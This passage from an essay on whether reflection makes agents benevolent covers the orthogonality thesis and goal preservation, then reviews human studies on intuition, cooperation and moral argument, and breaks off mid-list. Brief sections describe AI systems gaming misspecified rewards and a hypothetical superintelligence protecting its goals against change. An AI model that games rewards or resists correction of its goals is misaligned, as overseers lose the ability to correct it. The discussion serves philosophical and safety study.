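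The remaining route is for an agent to come to care about human welfare for its own sake. The LessWrong article calls this a moral shift of the kind Kant described, in which people who began by helping others as a means come to value helping in itself. For example, a student might volunteer at a hospital to improve her CV and still be visiting patients years after she got a job. Fox and Shulman thought such a shift unlikely in a powerful AI, because an agent that changes its goals is generally less likely to achieve its current ones.

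Fox and Shulman's general model of an intelligent agent was AIXI, a mathematical idealisation that learns to predict its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI can't revise what it counts as a reward, so it can't be evidence that an agent able to revise its goals would choose not to. Fox and Shulman need the argument about protecting goals to support that claim.

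### Orthogonality and the protection of goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the usual form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have enough memory for complicated goals, or an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

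The orthogonality thesis is about which motivations an intelligent agent could have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that few pairings of intelligence and motivation are impossible from the much stronger claim that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any set of motivations. Bostrom's arguments support the weaker claim, which would still be true if 99 out of 100 superintelligences turned out to be kind.

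He also argues that the thesis could be true even if moral realism is. There might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, but an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them, or it might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation.

A prediction about reflection requires the further claim that agents protect their final goals. Häggström illustrates it with a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The reasoning goes as follows:

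1. To decide which goal is better, the agent needs a standard.
2. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
3. If it switches, its future self will look after forests and wetlands and make few paperclips.
4. By its present standard, switching is therefore worse, and it keeps the goal it has.

If *U* stands for the number of paperclips and *V* for the health of ecosystems, the agent will switch only if

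$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch to } V] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U]$$

The agent compares keeping its goal with switching to a new one by how many paperclips it expects from each. It may fully understand how good the switch would be for ecosystems, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The argument applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will constantly change its plans and subgoals as it learns.

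The inequality holds in some situations. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine can read the maximiser's code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser obeys, because if it refuses, the other machine will destroy it and every paperclip in reach, whereas if it obeys, it will get a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Bostrom lists four reasons an agent might change its own goals. It may want others to trust it, others may have preferences about its goals, it may save memory by dropping a goal it will hardly ever use, or it may already want to have different goals. Someone who wants to become compassionate has a reason to change that comes from her present values, much as the starting-values hypothesis predicts.

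The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", not simply to maximise paperclips. He later admitted that this was somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals like maximising paperclips, which would be false if the Tall Order held.

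*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to treating an intelligent agent as an optimiser with one overriding goal. Language models adapt to the conversation, and their answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values, so they may have no single *U* to protect. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad criticises the broader thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, which are usually taken to include protecting their final goals. He argues that the leading defences of this thesis do not establish a version strong enough to show that AI will seek power and disempower humanity. The step-by-step argument is sound for an agent that has one clear goal and chooses its future goals by that goal alone, but we don't know how many agents are like that.

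### Agents that question their goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligence relies on two different senses of "intelligence". In their terms, instrumental intelligence is the ability to find good means to a given goal, while general intelligence also includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. A purely instrumental Go program considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider actions outside the game, such as robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why an agent that can do this wouldn't also ask whether some things matter more than winning at Go. People do ask such questions, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and lets the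 child win.

Häggström replies that the Go machine can think about all this but has no reason to be moved by the answer. He thinks it would probably respond to a proof that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments with "Yes, but so what". This seems right about a machine with one fixed goal. The adult at the chessboard already cares about the child, so she can appeal to that concern when she asks what the game is for. Müller and Cannon show that a general intelligence could raise the question, but not that every such agent would have concerns that support a benevolent answer.

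They can still point out that human beings revise their final goals. Dung replies that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise, or that AI systems may just differ from people in this respect. Häggström suggests that people revise their goals because they are confused about what they want. The claim about basic drives is hard to believe of someone who gives up a career to become a monk. Häggström's explanation is more plausible, but it could also apply to an AI if nobody had managed to give it a clear goal.

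The best argument on the optimists' side is based on that possibility. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, begins by asking what "maximise paperclips" means, and whether staples count, or paperclips that are 20 nanometres long or would snap on first use. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper together, a universe with no paper and nobody to use it contains no paperclips, and a machine trying to maximise them is much less dangerous. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn its final goal.

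Petersen argues that an agent can learn a final goal by seeking coherence. It can make a vague goal more exact by fitting it together with its beliefs and its other aims. Learning a final goal can seem impossible, because any standard a machine used to correct its goal would seem to have been its real goal all along, and changing the goal without a standard wouldn't be learning. Petersen thinks coherence avoids this problem because the demand for it is substantial enough to guide the process without being a goal itself.

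Petersen then tries to derive ethics from coherence. A coherent plan requires cooperation with one's future selves. But software can be copied, split and merged, so a machine would see no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant working for the same goal. Petersen says the machine should look backwards in the same way, and treat its designers' intentions as relevant to what its own goal is. Those intentions overlap with other people's, again with no sharp line between them. The machine would end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

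The step backwards looks weakest to me as a piece of reasoning the machine would have to accept.

A planner has a reason to care whether its successors share its goal, because they will carry out the plan. But it can know that its makers' intentions explain why it exists without adopting those intentions, just as people know that evolution shaped them to reproduce and still use contraception. There may also be many ways to make conflicting goals coherent, including ignoring most of them. Gibbard's Caligula is coherent, as Petersen notes. Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and he conceded that his argument would not apply to a machine with a simple goal, such as making a precisely specified paperclip.

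### Feeling what others feel

David Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, thinks that a mind that understood experience as well as it understood physics would be benevolent, though he agrees that intelligence and benevolence look like independent concepts at first. Sociopaths know that their victims suffer, but on Pearce's view they represent this suffering poorly. He compares a full-spectrum superintelligence to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. A mind with a perfected form of this ability would feel your pain as its own, and could no more casually hurt you than you could put your hand in a fire.

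This would answer Anna's objection that the toothache belongs to somebody else, since she would feel it too. But an agent that feels everyone's pain also has a reason to stop feeling it. Some of the students in Batson's experiment could leave, and a superintelligence might be able to switch off its ability to feel others' pain. Pearce could say that it would then no longer be a full-spectrum intelligence. That may be true, but it makes benevolence part of the definition, and a machine that never had the ability might be just as powerful. Pearce also doesn't promise that humanity would be safe in its present form, since he finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on walking the Earth.

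### The evidence from training

Dung also argues for orthogonality from the way developers build AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to maximise a reward function that the developers choose. Developers can train a system to excel at maximising more or less any such function, as long as rewards aren't too rare. They have often rewarded the wrong behaviour by accident. Some systems trained on video games learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points, because the score didn't match what the developers wanted. As these systems became more skilled, they got better at collecting points but no closer to playing the game as intended.

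These examples support the claim that a system can be competent without having sensible goals, at least in narrow tasks. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward function, and whether the argument extends to systems trained in other ways. The second question matters for language models, which learn from a great deal of human writing before any reinforcement learning begins. The argument is also only about which goals training produces. A system circling for points has not considered whether points are worth having, but an agent able to reflect might still change its goals after training.

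### Where idealised reflection would lead

Many philosophers hope to settle such questions by asking what an agent would value after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts, unlimited time and no mistakes in reasoning. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that such reflection does not pick out a single set of values. Someone has to specify how much the agent's mind may change, which experiences it has, and when the reflection ends. Different specifications can give different results, and choosing between them requires the values the process was supposed to supply.

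Two copies of the same woman, each with a thousand years to think, could reach different moral views without either making a mistake. One might begin with moral philosophy and come to distrust her special affection for her family. The other might spend her first decades nursing a dying brother and come to distrust any theory that treats such affection as a bias. If each then read everything the other had read, they could still interpret it differently. Carlsmith imagines a vastly enhanced version of himself whose values have become alien to him, and doubts that he would be bound to defer to it.

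Dependence on the route is a problem for the benevolence hypothesis, which needs many routes to lead to the same values. It is also a problem for the starting-values hypothesis, because the two women started with identical values. Häggström, drawing on a suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes an intermediate possibility in which agents' goals change towards one of a moderate number of end points, each attracting the agents whose initial goals are close to it. By contrast, the Tall Order gives all agents the same end point, and orthogonality makes almost every goal a possible end point.

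In *Convergence and Compromise*, part of the research organisation Forethought's 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether humanity, with advanced AI to help people reflect, would come to agree on the right values and be motivated to promote them. They think this is unlikely. People with very different values agree today that health and wealth matter, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. But once technology lets people get exactly what they want, a hedonist and a lover of wilderness may want quite different universes.

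Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there are objective moral truths, these may be so strange or demanding that people who learn them don't care to follow them. If there are none, they see little reason for people who start from different values and reflect in different ways to end up agreeing. They are more hopeful about bargaining. A minority who cared about the impartial good could trade with people who wanted other things, and both might get most of what they wanted, so long as nobody could gain by making threats. Such a bargain could greatly benefit strangers without making anyone more benevolent.

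## Experiments on quick and slow decisions to cooperate

Psychologists who study deliberation usually give people less than a minute to think, whereas philosophers can imagine an agent that reflects for a thousand years. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012) that even this brief deliberation made people less cooperative. Their paper inspired Li and Shirado's experiment on language models.

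In two of their experiments, groups of four anonymous people played a public goods game once. One experiment used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and the other used students in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned some players to decide within ten seconds and the rest to think for at least ten seconds first.

The students who had to hurry contributed 49.4% of their money on average, and those who had to wait contributed 40.8%, according to a recalculation by Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) in *Registered Replication Report*. With so few students, this 8.6 percentage point gap could have been due to chance. About half of the hurried students had missed the deadline, and Rand, Greene and Nowak left out everyone who had broken the time limits, which widened the gap to 15.3 points. They concluded that people give spontaneously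 and become greedier when they calculate.

### The social heuristics hypothesis

Rand's explanation, the social heuristics hypothesis, is that people get into the habit of cooperating because most of their everyday dealings are with people they will meet again, and cooperating with them brings benefits later. Someone who never covers a colleague's shift, for example, soon finds that nobody will cover theirs. In a one-off anonymous game the habit costs money, but a person in a hurry follows it anyway. With more time, the person realizes that contributing will bring nothing in return and keeps the money. People who have not benefited from cooperation in daily life won't have the habit, so they have no generous impulse for deliberation to remove. Even people who do have the habit may not be acting altruistically, since they can contribute without caring about the other players.

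Rand distinguishes pure cooperation, which cannot benefit the person who cooperates, from strategic cooperation, which can benefit them, for instance because other players can reward it in later rounds. The hypothesis predicts that deliberation should reduce only pure cooperation. Rand tested this in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Pure cooperation was 17.3% higher when experimenters promoted intuition than when they promoted deliberation, a difference of roughly six percentage points of a player's money. Strategic cooperation did not differ significantly. This pattern seemed to favour the self-interest hypothesis.

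### Twenty-one laboratories repeat the experiment

Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen organised a much larger replication of the experiment on students. It was registered, meaning that the laboratories committed to a method and an analysis before they collected any data. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the plan. Each player started with $4, or a similar amount in local currency.

Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries tested 3,596 people. Those who had to decide quickly contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait (95% confidence interval for the difference: −2.60 to 1.86). Results from individual laboratories ranged from 9.36 points less to 7.87 points more, about as much variation as chance alone would produce.

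However, 65.9% of the hurried players took longer than ten seconds, while only 7.5% of the others failed to wait. When Bouwmeester and colleagues left out everyone who had broken the time limits, as the original researchers had done, the hurried players contributed 10.37 points *more*. The choice of whom to count made a similar difference in earlier data:

| Extra contribution from players told to hurry (percentage points) | Everyone | Only those who kept to the time limits |
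|---|---|---|
| Original experiment on students | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Time-pressure studies in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Replication by Bouwmeester and colleagues | −0.4 | 10.4 |

Leaving people out can produce such a gap even if time pressure does nothing. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but the exclusions remove many people from one group and few from the other. Suppose there are 90 people in each group, and the instructions don't change what anyone contributes:

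1. In each group, 30 people are naturally quick and contribute 70% of their money, while 60 are slower and contribute 55%. Both groups average 60%.
2. The 60 slower people in the hurried group miss the deadline, so the researchers leave them out. The average for that group rises to 70%.
3. In the other group, even the quick people manage to wait ten seconds. Nobody drops out, and the average stays at 60%.

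The hurried group now appears ten points more generous, although nobody has changed their contribution. Rand and his colleagues had themselves found that slower people contribute less, so the assumption is realistic.

In *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* (2017), Rand replied that counting everyone has the opposite fault. If most people ignore an instruction, its average effect will be small even if it works well on those who follow it. Assuming that the late players were unaffected,

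$$\text{effect on players who met the deadline} = \frac{\text{average effect on everyone told to hurry}}{\text{share who met the deadline}}$$

The top of the confidence interval was 1.86 points and 34.1% of players met the deadline, so the true effect could be as large as 1.86 / 0.341 = 5.45 points. This is a fair point, but 5.45 is only about half of 10.37. For the whole gap to be real, the deadline would need to have made the late players less generous by roughly six points. Rand suggested a possible reason. The screen showed a countdown, which he had recommended, and players could still choose after it reached zero. Late players may have thought their choice no longer counted, or begun to deliberate after all. He acknowledged that he had thought of this only after seeing the results.

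Rand also checked whether players who met the deadline differed from the rest in ways that would explain the gap. He adjusted for traits such as trust, gender and experience with these games and still found a gap of 11.8 points, so those traits are unlikely to explain it. But the laboratories did not measure every trait that might make someone both quick and generous.

In another check, Rand found that excluding participants tended to increase the effect more in laboratories where the overall effect was larger (a correlation of 0.36), as he would expect if the exclusions were revealing a real effect. When he deliberately removed uncooperative people from the hurried group and cooperative people from the other group, the correlation was −0.56. This is weak evidence, because there were only 21 laboratories and their overall results varied little more than chance would predict.

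### Getting people to obey the clock

A better solution is to get nearly everyone to meet the deadline. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, recruited 935 people online in the United Kingdom. They let participants practise with the on-screen slider before explaining the game, and gave them a financial incentive to keep to the time limits. Most did, and those under time pressure cooperated more. According to the researchers, theirs was the first group unconnected with Rand's to find the effect using time pressure.

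The same researchers did not find the effect again in a larger project, *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021), which included two experiments with 3,653 people in total. In the first, 93.6% of the hurried players met a ten-second deadline. They contributed an average of 6.31 of their 10 tokens, against 6.43 for players who had to wait, which is no real difference. Poor compliance therefore can't be the only reason experiments fail to find the effect.

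Another possible reason is that people who have played before have learned that their first impulse costs them money. In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014), Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester reported several failed replications and noted that the effect had faded over time in studies on Mechanical Turk. In a 2013 survey, the median American worker on the site had played ten public goods games. But the 21-laboratory replication included 2,000 people who said they had never taken part in a study like it, and the hurried players among them contributed 2.19 points less than the others.

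### Pooling 82 experiments

A 2020 meta-analysis combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. The experimenters had tried to make people rely on intuition by hurrying them, giving them a second task to keep in mind, tiring them out beforehand, or encouraging them to trust their intuition or emotions. The meta-analysis included all participants, whether or not they had followed the instructions.

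Intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 percentage points overall, a statistically significant effect. But this result depended on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without those six, the estimate fell to 1 point, which was not statistically significant, and the remaining results were much more consistent with one another. If the true effect is 1 point, a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

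The six experiments may have measured how people respond to hints about what the experimenter wants, rather than the effect of intuition. Participants asked to decide with their hearts may guess that they are supposed to be nice, and those asked to use their heads may guess that they are supposed to look after themselves. A ten-second deadline gives no such hint. Appeals to emotion may instead be the only method that makes people rely on intuition, but the social heuristics hypothesis gave no reason to expect this.

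The result for these six experiments calls for some caution because the analysts separated them from the others after seeing how much studies of that general type disagreed. However, the preregistered studies alone also gave a small, non-significant estimate of 0.79 points.

Rand disagreed with this conclusion. His later meta-analysis, *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (2019), included every participant from 91 experiments on pure cooperation and found the effect he had predicted. He had seen an early version of the other analysis and thought it missed the effect because it left out games in which players move one after another. The other team added those games back, but still found no significant effect when they excluded the six emotion experiments.

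### Giving to a pot and taking from one

Other experiments suggest that the first impulse can be selfish. In the project by Isler and colleagues, some groups played the usual game, in which each of four players could put up to 10 tokens into the pot. In others, the pot already held 40 tokens and each player could take out up to 10. Taking nothing is equivalent to contributing everything, so the two games have identical payoffs.

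The second experiment shortened the deadline to five seconds. This made no difference to the average contribution in the giving game, but in the taking game, hurried players left less in the pot than players who had to wait. The difference was 5.1 percentage points among people who understood the game and 5.9 among people who didn't, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. The researchers think people feel an urge to take the money and need a moment to control it, which would mean that deliberation increases cooperation.

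But they also found some support for Rand in the giving game, where 4.8% of the players who had to wait contributed nothing, compared with 0.8% of the hurried players. They had not planned this comparison, and all the effects of time limits in the project were small.

Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) had already argued, in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, that ten seconds is too long to isolate intuition. In most experiments, people could also study the instructions for as long as they liked before the clock started. When Capraro and Cococcioni put the time limit on the instructions page, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell. This may be a purer test of intuition, but people who have only seconds to read the rules are also more likely to misunderstand them. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021) reports that people given a distracting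 second task cooperated less. However, *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024) notes that distraction and time pressure have not always had the same effect.

### Whether players understand the game

Many players don't realise that contributing costs them money. Isler and colleagues report that 45.6% of participants in the original online experiment, and 35.9% in the 21-laboratory replication, failed to work out what was best for themselves, what was best for the group, or both. If these players contribute less after thinking longer, it may only be because they have understood the rules.

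Misunderstanding does not seem to have hidden an effect in the replication. Among the 2,304 people who answered both questions correctly, hurried players contributed 0.64 points less than the others, a difference that is again close to zero.

More surprisingly, in 19 of the 21 laboratories, people who were told to wait and understood the game still contributed more than half of their money on average. They answered the comprehension questions after deciding, so some may have understood the game only later. Even so, many seem to have known that contributing would cost them money and done it anyway. This is hard to explain under the self-interest hypothesis, although its defenders can say that half a minute is too short for a generous impulse to wear off. The players also received no reasons for or against giving, unlike people in experiments on moral argument.

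These people weren't necessarily altruistic, either. Isler and colleagues attribute most of the cooperation in their experiments to strong reciprocity, a willingness to make a sacrifice if one expects others to do the same. Someone with this attitude may contribute six tokens if she thinks the others will contribute about six, and nothing if she thinks they will contribute nothing. She is not simply selfish, but she doesn't give everyone's good equal weight.

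### What the speed of a decision shows

Researchers have also let people decide at their own pace and looked at whether quicker choices are more generous. But people decide quickly for different reasons, so speed doesn't by itself show that a choice reflects a human instinct. A committed vegetarian, for example, immediately chooses lentils over steak.

In *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues combined eight studies with 5,232 participants. Social value orientation measures how much people care about what others receive compared with what they receive themselves. People who cared a lot about others were quick to cooperate, while strongly individualistic people were quick to keep their money. People with weaker preferences took longer and made less extreme choices. The researchers attribute the slower decisions to conflict between options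 that are about equally attractive.

The starting-values hypothesis predicts that thinking will move kind and selfish people further apart. The two groups did behave in opposite ways in these studies, but the quickest decisions were the most extreme, probably because the people who made them had little to think about. The results therefore don't support the hypothesis. A fair test would need researchers to randomly assign how long each person thinks.

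### Giving and honesty

Cooperation depends partly on what people expect others to do, but giving in the dictator game does not. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined dictator game experiments and found that intuition had no overall effect on giving.

An average effect of zero could hide opposite effects in different people. Rand, Brescoll and colleagues (2016), in *Social heuristics and social roles*, proposed that it hides a difference between women and men. They argued that people expect women to be altruistic and penalise them more than men when they aren't, so women are more likely to develop a habit of giving. In a meta-analysis of 22 experiments, 13 of them new, they found that intuition increased giving among women but not among men.

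An early version of the analysis by Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens instead found that intuition had no effect on women and made men give less. In both analyses, intuition was more favourable to giving among women than among men. But the result from Rand and Brescoll's team implies that deliberation makes women less generous, whereas the other result implies that it makes men more generous. Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens also ran a new experiment designed so that opposite effects would not cancel out. It gave little sign that such differences explain the overall result, so the simplest conclusion is that a little extra thinking time does not affect giving much in either sex.

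Honesty is a different kind of moral behaviour from cooperation, and telling the truth, like keeping a promise, need not be altruistic. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer argued in 2012 that honesty requires time and a lack of justifications for lying. If they are right, a person's first impulse may be to tell a profitable lie.

Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, reviewed research on truth-telling, cooperation, altruism and several other social behaviours. He concluded that intuition mainly favours self-preservation. People acting on intuition avoid being harmed, dislike getting less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so could put themselves at risk. This differs from Rand's view that people are spontaneously generous, but it doesn't imply that deliberation makes people benevolent. Someone who stops to think may overcome a fear of being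 exploited and cooperate, or may realise that harming another person carries no risk.

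## Whether moral argument changes what people do

A moral argument might change behaviour even where a few extra seconds of thought do not. Aristotle said people study ethics to become good, and many later philosophers have hoped that moral reasoning has this effect. If it does, people who argue about right and wrong for a living should behave better than colleagues who don't.

### Ethics professors

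*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compares the moral views and self-reported behaviour of ethicists with those of other professors. In 2009, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five American states. Of the 573 who answered, 198 were philosophers specialising in ethics, 208 were other philosophers and 167 taught other subjects. The professors first rated how morally good or bad various acts were, and then reported what they did themselves.

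For most kinds of conduct, including eating meat, giving to charity and donating blood, the researchers had to rely on these reports. They checked a few things directly by looking up voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association, and by sending professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
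|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported eating it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Rated giving 10% of one's income to charity as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income they reported giving (donors only) | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Rated not consistently answering students' emails as bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Average number of replies to the three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

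Professors' opinions about eating meat differed far more than their behavior did. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only somewhat less likely to have eaten one at their last evening meal. They looked better on another question, where 27% said they never ate such meat, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 13% of professors outside philosophy. Some professors probably understated how much meat they ate. Of those who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal, but that figure should have been no more than about 14% if their answers were accurate.

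There was a similar gap for charity. Only 9% of ethicists said that a typical professor need not donate anything, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. But ethicists reported giving no larger a share of their income than professors outside philosophy. To measure generosity directly, Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half of the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they returned the questionnaire. The response rate among ethicists was 59% with or without the offer, while among other philosophers the offer raised it from 59% to 67%. However, $10 may be too little to influence a professor.

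About half of the professors claimed to answer every email from a student. Of 122 who said this and received all three test emails, only 31% answered all three, though some professors later explained that they had been thinking of students whose names they recognised.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also gave each professor one point for each of seven kinds of good conduct. The averages were 4.4 for ethicists, 4.3 for other philosophers and 4.5 for professors outside philosophy. Scores varied equally within all three groups, so the ethicists weren't split between unusually good and unusually bad people.

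These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that moral reflection reliably improves people, but they don't come from an experiment, since the professors chose their own subjects. If people who behaved worse than average were drawn to ethics, reflection might have raised them to the average. Schwitzgebel and Rust assume this didn't happen, which is plausible but unproven.

### Haidt on reasoning after the fact

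The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that people usually reach moral judgements by intuition and construct their reasons afterwards. For example, a woman who wants the steak decides that it's fine to order it, and then remembers that the restaurant buys from a local farm. This theory would explain why expertise in ethics has so little effect, since an ethics professor might only be better than other people at thinking of such reasons. Haidt later wrote of a "rationalist delusion" about what moral reasoning can do. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, presented their findings as a challenge to the view he was criticising.

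Yet the findings fit Haidt's theory badly in one respect. If professors used their skill to justify what they were going to do anyway, ethicists' views should match their conduct unusually well. But across all the measures, the correlation was 0.16 for ethicists and 0.15 for each of the other groups. Most of the ethicists also condemned eating meat, whereas skilled rationalisers who liked it should have concluded that it was permissible. Of the ethicists who condemned it, 27% had eaten meat at their last evening meal. Reasoning seems to have influenced their beliefs much more than their conduct.

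Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, replied more generally that reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgement before it is complete, and that automatic judgements may themselves result from earlier reflection. A man who concluded years ago that it is wrong to hit children may now recoil without thinking when he sees it happen. An experimenter who observed only the recoil would miss the reasoning that produced it.

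Haidt gives social influence a large role in moral judgement, so he plays down private reasoning more than argument between people. A friend might persuade someone to stop eating meat even if he would never have persuaded himself. Ethics professors who reflect alone are therefore a poor test of how arguments affect people who hear them from someone else.

### A class on eating meat

Students provide a better test because researchers can decide which arguments they hear. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) disagreed beforehand about what their experiment, reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, would show. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer had taught the ethics of eating meat and expected their students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, thinking of the ethicists, expected no detectable change.

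They divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels, who argued that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. The other read an article by Singer, who argued that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when the money could save lives. Both groups then discussed their article for 50 minutes and could watch a related video. Assignment was only roughly random in the first term and more haphazard in the second, because the researchers could not fully control who enrolled in which discussion.

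About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had discussed charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to exclude small snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell by about six percentage points in the meat group and stayed the same in the charity group.

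Among the students with enough receipts to judge, only one appeared to have become vegetarian, so the drop in meat eating came from many people cutting down a little. It lasted at least several weeks. Another part of the experiment gave students a $10 voucher for one restaurant and found no effect, with 10% of each group choosing a meal without meat. But only a third of the students used the voucher, and the result is compatible with a difference of almost six percentage points in either direction.

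The students' opinions only weakly predicted their purchases. The correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of purchases that contained meat was −0.13. The class may therefore have worked partly by means other than convincing students. Some had watched upsetting footage of factory farms. Every teaching assistant who led a discussion on meat was also a vegetarian, and students might have wanted to imitate them.

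The follow-up by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, addressed both possibilities. All 730 students read Rachels, but only about half saw the film, and most of the assistants were not vegetarians. For comparison, the researchers used receipts from 226 students who had not taken the courses.

| Share of purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat | Before | After |
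|---|---|---|
| First experiment: discussed meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| First experiment: discussed charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Follow-up: discussed meat, with film | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| Follow-up: discussed meat, without film | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Follow-up: not in the courses | 52.0% | 53.0% |

The drop without the film could be due to chance. When the researchers counted purchases of every size, the share with meat in that group fell from 29.8% to 25.1%, which was barely statistically significant. They had receipts for 113 of the students who took the class, about half as many as planned. Meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the assistant was a vegetarian. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54% overall, and the film had no detectable effect on opinions. So a vegetarian teacher isn't necessary, and a film probably isn't either, though the film may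 well have made the effect on purchases larger.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante on 215 economics students. Some heard about the effects of meat on the climate and the health benefits of eating less meat. The share of their meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. Better health is a selfish reason to eat less meat, so this is weaker evidence about moral argument. But the experiment followed students for longer than the Riverside experiments did, and it suggests that the effects of a single class wear off.

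Students might respond to such a class even if professors no longer do. Schwitzgebel has suggested that people mostly try to be about as good as their peers. A class can change a student's idea of what others think and do, while an ethicist already knows that most of the department eats meat. Another philosopher, Eddy Nahmias, proposed that any change philosophy causes in professors happened when they were undergraduates. That could explain why ethicists behave like other philosophers, but it doesn't as easily explain why they behave like professors of other subjects.

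Discussing charity was less successful. The first experiment did not record donations, but asked whether students planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. Those who had read Singer's case against luxury agreed less than those who had read about meat (averaging −0.33 and 0.04 respectively, on a scale from −3 to 3). They may have resented the demand or realised how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts $200 a month in restaurants as a luxury. Rachels asks less of his readers, and many of them already accept his premises that animal suffering is bad and that people need a good reason to cause it. Students who cut down on meat may therefore have been applying values they already had, as the starting-values hypothesis predicts. Testing this would require knowing how the class affected people who did not already care about animals.

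### A contest for the best argument

Schwitzgebel had also tried and failed several times to write arguments that would make people give more to charity. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compares stories with arguments in four experiments, and finds that stories about children rescued by donations increased giving, while the researchers' own philosophical arguments did not. Those arguments may just have been bad ones, since *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020) reports that an argument based on Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond did raise donations.

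Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman announced a contest with a $1,000 prize for the argument that raised donations most. Entries had to be fairly dry philosophy, without stories or vivid emotional appeals. The organisers tested 20 entries, then compared the best five with a passage from a school physics textbook. Participants read one text and learned that they had a one in ten chance of a $10 bonus. Before they knew whether they had won, they chose how much of it they would give to one of six charities.

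The winning argument, by Matthew Lindauer and Singer, concerns trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children in poor countries. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A donation of $25 can prevent someone from going blind.
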